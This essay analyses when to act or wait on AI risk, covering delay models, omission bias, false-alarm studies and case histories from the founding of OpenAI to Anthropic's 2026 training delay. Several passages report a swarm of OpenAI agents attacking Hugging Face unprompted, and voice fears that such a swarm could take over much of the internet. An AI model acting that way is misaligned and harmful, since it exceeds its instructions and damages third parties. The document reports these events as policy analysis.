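Different kinds of work lose value at different rates. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, lists some reasons to work early and others to wait. People see distant dangers less clearly, so work on the details of a particular AI system is better done when the system is close enough to study. Other work has to start early because it takes time to change the course of a field, improve one's own skills and build up a group of researchers. Some problems also need many steps that must happen in sequence,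 and hiring ten times as many people in the final year won't replace ten years of such steps. Ord recommended more work in the following decade on setting the course, self-improvement and growth. His argument supports delaying some tasks while working on others in the meantime.

How long anyone can wait depends on when AI becomes transformative. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to date this precisely, and that both individuals and the field as a whole should plan for the full range of dates. In the campaign example, a donor who sees a 30% chance that AI overtakes her before she acts, and expects no other loss from delay, should use s = 0.7 rather than pick a single date. With 80% accuracy, that favours waiting. But if every donor reasons this way, nobody will have prepared for the 30% chance that AI comes first. That is a reason to spread the field's work over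 early and late dates.

### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 working paper applies similar reasoning to AI developers, who may have to choose between launching a superintelligent system now and waiting for it to become safer. Delaying a launch changes the risk, so it isn't inaction in the sense used here. Still, the model shows what has to happen during a delay to make it worthwhile.

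Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might live for about 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If only their years of life count, launching superintelligence at once is better than never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

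Waiting may be better than either. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk. At a risk of 50%, another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which far outweighs the 2.5% chance of dying first. At a risk of 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which only matches the chance of dying. Developers who start at 50% should therefore wait roughly nine years. This is a simplified version of Bostrom's model, in which the best delay is also usually a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

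The nine-year delay is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk during that time, so the model gives donors no reason to stop funding safety work until AI is safer. Very fast progress in safety research would shorten the best delay, because the risk would soon become small. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

The short delays Bostrom finds depend on what he counts. A 3% annual discount on future years lengthens the best delay because it makes the distant benefits of a cure less attractive. Ordinary medical progress would also lengthen it. In the simplified version of his model, if doctors cut the death rate to 1 in 200 a year without superintelligence, the best delay would rise from nine years to about 22. Bostrom also left future people out of the calculation, though he noted that counting them would matter to any overall judgement. If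 they count, his own 2003 argument allows delays of millions of years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

### Survival as a way of keeping options open

According to the argument from option value, humanity should survive now and let later generations judge whether its future is worth having. A similar calculation can estimate how much that option is worth. Suppose the future is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Survival is then worth 1.2 if later generations can't change course. If they could recognise and stop every bad future, it would be worth 6. If they could stop only one bad future in ten, it would be worth 6 − 0.9 × 4.8 = 1.68, only 0.48 more than if they couldn't stop any.

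Critics of the argument think the true share is low, because people in the worst futures would lack the power to stop them. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes an introduction by DiGiovanni, which adds that civilisations spread across distant stars may be too far apart to coordinate, even if most want to stop the same harm. A commenter on the piece pointed out that keeping options open is most valuable to the person who will choose among them. But humanity would make the later choice, not the person keeping options open now, and it might punish outsiders severely or accept terrible suffering for the sake of an ideal.

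In this example, survival is worth having even without the option. If the bad future were worth −20 instead, survival with no later choice would be worth −2, and its value would be positive only if later generations could stop more than a quarter of the bad futures. The option therefore matters most to someone who is close to thinking the future is bad on balance, but that person is also the least likely to trust later generations with the choice.

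The argument gives little support to leaving AI alone. A misaligned AI that took control would take away humanity's choices even if it killed no one. A permanent constitution enforced by AI systems could do the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to keep choices open, including a temporary ban on claims to resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

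## Experiments and surveys on inaction, warnings and reputation

A donor can use models of spending and timing to work out what she ought to do, but she needs measurements to learn why people hold back and how much a mistaken warning damages credibility. Most of these measurements come from research on vaccines and weather, so their usefulness for AI depends on how similar the cases are. Inaction here means declining to take a step that would lower a risk, such as vaccinating a child or issuing a warning.

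### Vaccines that kill fewer children than the disease

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than failures to act that cause equal or greater harm. Ritov and Baron (1990) tested for it in four experiments with students in *Reluctance to vaccinate*. In the first, 53 undergraduates read about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children. The students had to name the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory.

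Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 leaves fewer children dead. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, while 57% chose a number from 1 to 8 and 23% would accept no deaths. Some of them may have objected to compulsion. The scale also stopped at 10, so a careless answer would almost always look like reluctance.

Ritov and Baron removed much of this doubt with another question, which asked the same students to suppose that the side effects would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The share who accepted 9 deaths rose to 47%, although the vaccine saved as many lives as before. Many students had evidently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price made no difference, so cost wasn't the reason.

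In the last experiment, 40 students said how many children in 100,000 the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their own child. Their average answer was 2,584 when the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, and 10,693 when it killed 1,000. Ritov and Baron say that most of their participants showed no bias. That is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where 80% set a limit below 9, but in the last one a minority who gave very large answers could easily have produced the averages.

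Missing information about side effects increased the reluctance to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron told 30 students that only some children were susceptible to the side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, but 18 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 3 became more willing. When the unidentifiable group was instead at risk from the flu, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing. If people react similarly to AI policy, they will worry about how a campaign might go wrong and pay less attention to equally large unknowns about what happens without one.

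*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people favoured omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act will be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time (54% to 71% across the interval). Some of the paper's tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true average may be lower.

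The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication by Jamison, Yay and Feldman, also covered morality and blame. The evidence that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose inaction themselves.

### Error or fear of blame

Ritov and Baron consider reluctance to vaccinate a mistake, because a child who is less likely to die with the vaccine than without it would want to have it, whatever the cause of death. They accept that a parent might feel more regret if the vaccine killed her child than if the flu did, but answer that she would then be putting her own feelings before the child's safety. Their students mostly cited responsibility to explain their reluctance. One expected to feel "more responsible" for a death from the vaccine,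 and added that this sounded strange.

In an earlier study that Ritov and Baron describe, participants could choose between a disease that killed 20% of patients and a treatment that cured it but killed 15%. In 13% of cases they refused the treatment and said they didn't want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the treatment was the deadlier option, only 2% preferred it. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether parents' reluctance to vaccinate is an omission, and whether it is a bias.

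Fear of blame can be realistic. In 1987 the only American manufacturer of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough set aside 70% of the price for legal claims. Courts had held the maker of one polio vaccine liable for the rare cases of polio the vaccine caused, but nobody had sued the maker of a rival vaccine, which was less safe overall because it sometimes failed to protect people. A company in this position has good reason to prefer inaction, even if the public would be better off with more vaccines.

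A donor who wants to reduce AI risk should count blame in r, the reputational term in the earlier formula, only if it would make her later work less effective. If she turns down a worthwhile campaign only because criticism would be unpleasant, she makes the mistake that Ritov and Baron describe, unless she also believes, as in the debate about paralysis, that causing harm is worse in itself than allowing it.

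People may also be blamed for doing nothing. Ritov and Baron mention that the bias can favour action instead when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. An official in charge of AI safety who ignored a danger would probably lose more credibility than a private donor who gave nothing, so r may be small or even negative for the official when it is large for the donor.

### False alarms about weather

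The "cry-wolf effect" is a drop in people's willingness to heed warnings after false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested it with a computer game in which players decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. They analysed the results of 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

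Most of the students received advice from a program. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program advised salting. The last column compares how often students followed the advice with how often students without advice made the same choices, so 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

| Chance of freezing that triggered a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
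|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold for advising students to salt from a 20% to a 10% chance added nine false alarms and reduced trust by 0.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Compliance fell by about a tenth, but this understates how much influence the advice lost, because students would often have made the recommended choice without it. The part of their behaviour that the advice changed shrank by about two-thirds, from 0.16 to 0.05. Some of this drop was a sensible response to worse advice, since salting at a 10% chance wastes money.

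Warning too rarely also caused problems. With a 40% trigger, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students followed its advice no more than if they had received none. Someone who stays silent to protect her credibility may therefore lose it if the danger turns out to be real.

Stating the probability of freezing helped more than warning less often. When the program with the 20% trigger also gave this probability, the average expected cost fell from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, although the rise could be due to chance. Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% made no clear difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

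Evidence from real storms is similar but less certain. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether people had taken shelter, so they inferred that false alarms made people ignore warnings.

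For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in the weeks after 17 storms or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. In their statistical model, a rise of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%. If 50 of 100 people would have sheltered and the other 50 done nothing, such a rise would reduce the number sheltering to 38.

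It is less clear that lost trust explains this. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. Their ratings didn't predict whether they took protective action. People may have learned from experience without being able to report it, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. Four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States later suggested that worries about a complacent public may be exaggerated.

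### Why a single catastrophe is different

People in Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings and see some of them come true, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to credit the forecaster. People who warn only of extinction can therefore look wrong or remain unproven, but they can't be seen to be right. To gain credibility, they have to predict smaller events that others can check, such as whether a particular model will deceive its testers.

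Large stakes also justify more false alarms. In the road-salting game, a warning was worthwhile at a 20% chance because the penalty was five times the cost of salting. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as a precaution, a warning is worthwhile at a chance of one in a thousand. On average, 999 of every thousand such warnings would be false alarms, even if the forecaster's probabilities were perfect. If someone issues ten independent warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true, there is about a 90% chance that none will come true.

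A warning that prevents a disaster may look like a false alarm. If a company withdraws a dangerous model because researchers spoke up, the public sees only that no disaster followed. Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem because salting a road or hiding in a cellar doesn't stop the frost or the tornado, so people can still see that the forecast was right.

People may forgive a warning that proves wrong if it was reasonable at the time. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a justified warning about an event that didn't happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning with no good basis. A researcher who says an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster is probably easier to forgive than one who says it will cause one. But audiences have no record of AI catastrophes to check such estimates against, whereas they can check a weather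 forecaster's probabilities over hundreds of nights.

### Warnings about AI

Critics say that talk about existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If they are right, people who work on those harms might come to oppose work on existential risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this criticism with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

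Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them much more anyway. The experiments had enough participants to detect quite small effects. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

Attention might still shift in ways that such an experiment can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. A foundation with a fixed budget can be equally worried about both kinds of harm and still pay for work on only one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers policy and public discussion.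 It concludes that the claim that existential risk distracts from current harms is largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown. This is somewhat reassuring about institutions, but attention to current harms could have grown faster without competition from existential risk.

People can also accept a warning without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and the paper argues for a change of campaign strategy.

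People may avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to AI. Yet in several polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so most of the public doesn't seem to find the idea absurd.

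A message that fails to mobilise people has a small d, the amount by which it lowers the risk. But r may also be small, because people can ignore a message and still respect the person who gave it. To measure r directly, researchers could show one group a warning from a named scientist, tell them later that the predicted event hadn't happened, and ask whether they would listen to her next warning. A second group would see only the next warning.

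Such an experiment would have to be large. If half of the second group would listen, each group would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, and about 9,800 for the same chance of detecting a fall to 48%.

### Damage to a movement's standing

A movement can lose credibility without making a false prediction. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, effective altruism became associated with the conduct of FTX's founder, a former donor to the movement who was later convicted of fraud. Surveys of attitudes to the movement before and after the collapse can show part of the damage, but the results depend heavily on who is surveyed.

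Suppose 5% of the public had heard of effective altruism and half of them came to think worse of it. That would change the views of 2.5% of the population, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could miss. But if 20 officials decided whether AI researchers got a hearing, and five of them stopped answering the movement's emails, the movement would lose a quarter of its access. A poll of the public could therefore show almost no change even when r was large.

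Surveys of the movement's own members instead measure things such as whether they still trust its leaders and intend to keep donating. This matters for r because later work on AI depends on their money and labour. People who left in disgust are less likely to answer, so the surveys tend to understate the loss. Falling cryptocurrency prices may also have reduced donations around the same time, and that part of the drop wouldn't be reputational damage.

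### Estimating r from this evidence

The road-salting experiment allows a rough estimate of r. Suppose that a research group's later advice would lower the risk by 10 in a million if officials trusted the group as much as they do now, and that a public warning has a 90% chance of looking false. If a false alarm reduced the group's influence by a tenth, as the fall in compliance suggests, r would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 in a million. If it reduced the group's influence by two-thirds, as the smaller effect of the advice suggests, r would be 6 in a million. A warning that directly lowers the risk by one in a million would be slightly worthwhile in the first case and clearly harmful in the second.

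Both figures are probably too high for one ordinary warning, because the students had seen nine extra false alarms. But they may be too low for a warning of extinction, which no later success can make up for, or for a group that depends on a few officials. The tornado studies involve real danger, but differences between counties could make the effect of false alarms look larger or smaller than it is.

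The work on omission bias helps with the narrower question of whether a backfire would damage credibility more than a failure to act. It may exaggerate the difference, because people can blame someone in a hypothetical case without ignoring her advice in a real one. Hoes and Gilardi's result is a reason to lower r for campaigners who fear that they will turn the public against work on present harms. They would be wrong to conclude that warnings do no damage, since people may stay concerned about AI and still lose trust in the speaker. Treating the message tests as evidence about trust would lead to the opposite mistake of setting r too high.

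The FTX collapse is a poor guide to how much harm an honest mistake would do, because people judge fraud more severely than a failed prediction. The collapse is more relevant to a group deciding whether to rely on one rich donor or a few famous supporters, since such a group could lose a lot even if all its warnings are sound.

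## What past attempts to reduce AI risk show

Past attempts to reduce AI risk provide a check on estimates of r from weather warnings and vaccines. In the best-known cases, people tried to make AI safer, and others later blamed their attempts for making it more dangerous or for wasting credibility. Whether the blame is fair depends on what would have happened without the attempt. Inaction here means not making that particular attempt, such as not founding a company or not publishing a letter.

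### The founding of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote in an email that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Emails that OpenAI later published show that he also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

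Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two other OpenAI founders as saying he worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship.

The founders were therefore comparing OpenAI with a Google monopoly, not with a world in which nobody built AI. A second strong laboratory weakens a monopoly, but it also gives the first one a reason to hurry, which is how critics say the plan backfired. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes this charge in its title. Musk, who left after a few years, also complained about what the nonprofit had become (Fortune, 2023). By then his new company, xAI, was selling its own chatbot.

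Dario Amodei also left OpenAI, and told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his colleagues didn't feel its leaders were taking their concerns seriously. They founded Anthropic, which he now runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says they hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's safety practices and that the overall risk would be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

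Anyone who distrusts the existing companies and can raise enough money can argue that somebody less careful will otherwise build advanced AI first. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the founder who is most optimistic about her own company decides for everyone that there will be another competitor. But the emails show only how fast the founders believed DeepMind would move without a rival, not whether they were right.

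### Training on human feedback

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, wanted to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended his decision to do this work and rejected the arguments that it had done more harm than good. He added that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on safety.

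Christiano's critics argued that RLHF made chatbots useful enough to attract vast investment. One commenter on his post said it "isn't that crazy" to think that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment. Someone in the same discussion guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2% to 5%. RLHF would be responsible for only part of that share, because ChatGPT's underlying model was also much better than those in earlier chatbots.

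The best evidence about what would have happened without the earlier work is that several people were already working towards similar products. Another comment on Christiano's post named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, and argued that he would have done this or something equally good anyway. The commenter also thought that cruder methods would probably have worked just as well without RLHF.

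This defence also reduces the credit Christiano can claim. If others would have developed RLHF at about the same time, his work did little either to hasten commercial use or to make models safer. To claim a large benefit and only a small harm, he would need to show that his version was safer than the one others would have built, or that developing it earlier helped safety research more than it helped sales. The same commenter saw a problem with the timing, because most follow-up research had worked poorly on GPT-3, the strongest model OpenAI had in 2020.

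### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concerns about malicious use and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The company released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to look for misuse, and released the full model that November.

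When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, critics thought the danger was overstated and the secrecy bad for science. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described mockery on Reddit and press coverage claiming that research was becoming "too dangerous to release". The feared misuse was spam and fake news, so the press had exaggerated a limited warning.

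The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, by contrast, supported withholding the full version of GPT-2. On a test of predicting words in long passages, GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better. OpenAI put the previous best result at 99, and people score about 1 or 2. GPT-2 used much the same algorithm as its predecessors with more data and computing power, so part of the article's warning, which has held up well, was that further increases might bring further surprises.

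The evidence about the alternative is better here than in the other cases, because people outside OpenAI built the model themselves. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students with no background in language modelling had replicated it by August, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so. Withholding the model therefore delayed access for people with the necessary skills by at most about six months. Some of the groups also released their versions in stages, so OpenAI's example had some influence.

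OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released, which could mean either that the model was harmless or that the caution worked.

At least one writer still remembers OpenAI's delay in publishing GPT-2 in 2019. When Anthropic announced a delay in November 2026, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it with the words "I have heard this song since 2019." This shows that a loss of credibility can last seven years and affect a different company. It doesn't show how many people share the reaction, or whether any of them make decisions about AI. The writer also has other reasons for distrust, including Anthropic's financial interests, and might have been just as dismissive if OpenAI had published GPT-2 right away.

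### The pause letter and the California bill

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer announced that it would do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the idea "made little sense back then" because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but a pause could also have given governments time to write laws, which they could do without a deceptive model to study.

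California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made developers of large models liable in some circumstances for "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

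One argument in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. If people became less vigilant as a result, the risk from smaller models could rise. But smaller models would be unregulated with or without the bill, so the argument favours a veto only if the loss of vigilance would add more risk than regulating large models would remove. It also supports a broader law rather than no law.

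Supporters thought the bill did some good even though it was vetoed. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble but said the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

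Like Calvin's side, Anthropic (2026) claims credit for this, saying that voluntary safety policies like its own helped to inform both laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also treats these policies as a foundation for the laws. The two explanations are compatible, since the defeated bill may have created the demand for a law and the companies' policies may have supplied its content. But crediting each side with all of SB 53 would count the same achievement twice.

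There was also resistance in Washington, where opponents of state regulation tried in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) connects the continuing debate to the states' lead in regulating AI. SB 1047 may have contributed to this resistance, but so may every other state law on AI, and companies that operate nationally would have disliked facing different rules in different states anyway.

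### Restraint in 2026

Companies can also try to reduce the risk by holding back. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point about competitors "blazing ahead".

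Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge on the basis of a forecast, and nobody saw what a pause under it would have done. The pledge still had some effects. Anthropic credits it with better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is the company's own account, but the timing is consistent with it. Rivals may take the next such pledge less seriously now that Anthropic has abandoned this one before it was tested.

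In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in September, when he called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

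Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese officials and media treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Later that month, a White House accord with AI companies still recommended steps similar to using evaluators. The essay may have helped bring this about, but the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had already alarmed people.

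Critics distrusted Amodei. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added to the suspicion in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before. The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

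Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, a safety report could increase the risk it describes, but outsiders can't tell how much this concern, rather than commercial secrecy, explains the redactions.

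On 30 November, shortly after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to research ways of making later models more capable. Amodei said six weeks was a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

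The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and otherwise improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate, it would average about 1.7 times the old rate. It has also continued smaller experiments during the delay. The delay could still matter because of what the company does with the time, and Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work.

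Tech Trenches objects that nobody can verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. But in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal penalties, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives no sign that they punished Anthropic for it.

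Amodei also says that Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Yet by September, even a critic like Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead. A leading company can evidently show some restraint on its own and stay competitive. A company in third place might not be able to, and a long halt in training would set a company back more than a late release.

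### When acting late had costs

Most of these disputes are about things people did, but the same record includes failures to act. These attract less blame, as one would expect from research on omission bias.

Anthropic's work on biological weapons risk shows how waiting for evidence can fail. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before such studies finished. A government that waits for a conclusive trial may therefore always be judging outdated models. Anthropic added the safeguards without waiting for a clear answer, and found the burden reasonable.

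Lawmaking has been slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In November 2026, more than three years after the pause letter, he was still offering an early outline of a federal law on frontier AI. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he also fears that a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, preparation should have started before the danger was obvious.

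The attack on Hugging Face happened while the federal government was leaving AI companies to police themselves. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Mandatory testing might have exposed the agents' behaviour earlier, or the testers might have missed it, as OpenAI did. The case against inaction here is incomplete, as is the case against founding OpenAI, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

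### What such cases cannot show

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can miss Anthropic's effect on AI risk because the two companies influence each other. Amodei has called their history "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company, but in a real experiment the treatment given to one group doesn't reach the other. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies compete for the same staff and customers, and Anthropic tries to change how its rivals behave. If it succeeds, they will become as careful as it is, and the comparison will show no benefit. If it provokes them to hurry, every company will move faster, and the comparison will miss that harm too.

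The famous cases are also a selected sample. Suppose people make 100 attempts to reduce the risk, of which 80 help and 20 do harm. If one in 20 of the helpful attempts and half of the harmful ones become famous, there will be 4 famous successes and 10 famous failures. A reader who knew only these cases would conclude that 71% of attempts backfire, when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because companies publicise their successes, and a private warning that only annoys an official leaves no public record. The famous cases also leave out people who considered an attempt and decided against it.

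The surviving documents are also biased. Many of OpenAI's founding emails became public through a lawsuit, and the company chose others to publish while defending itself. Christiano, Calvin and Amodei were judging work they had spent years on or staked their reputations on. Their statements are good evidence of what they intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

Past attempts to reduce AI risk are hard to judge mainly because the outcome that matters most, an AI catastrophe, hasn't occurred. Suppose that founding OpenAI either raised the total risk of a catastrophe to 20% or lowered it to 5%, and that a tenth of the risk fell in the years up to 2026. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe so far would be 98% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now be 50.4% confident that founding OpenAI lowered the risk, so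 a decade without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about which case is true.

It is easier to learn about smaller effects, such as how soon others replicate a model, whether rivals copy a policy, or whether officials still answer a researcher's letters. An organisation could write down its predictions about such effects before it acts and let outsiders check them afterwards. Anthropic, for example, could tell its evaluators now what it expects its six-week delay to achieve, and which results would persuade it that the delay had only helped its competitors.
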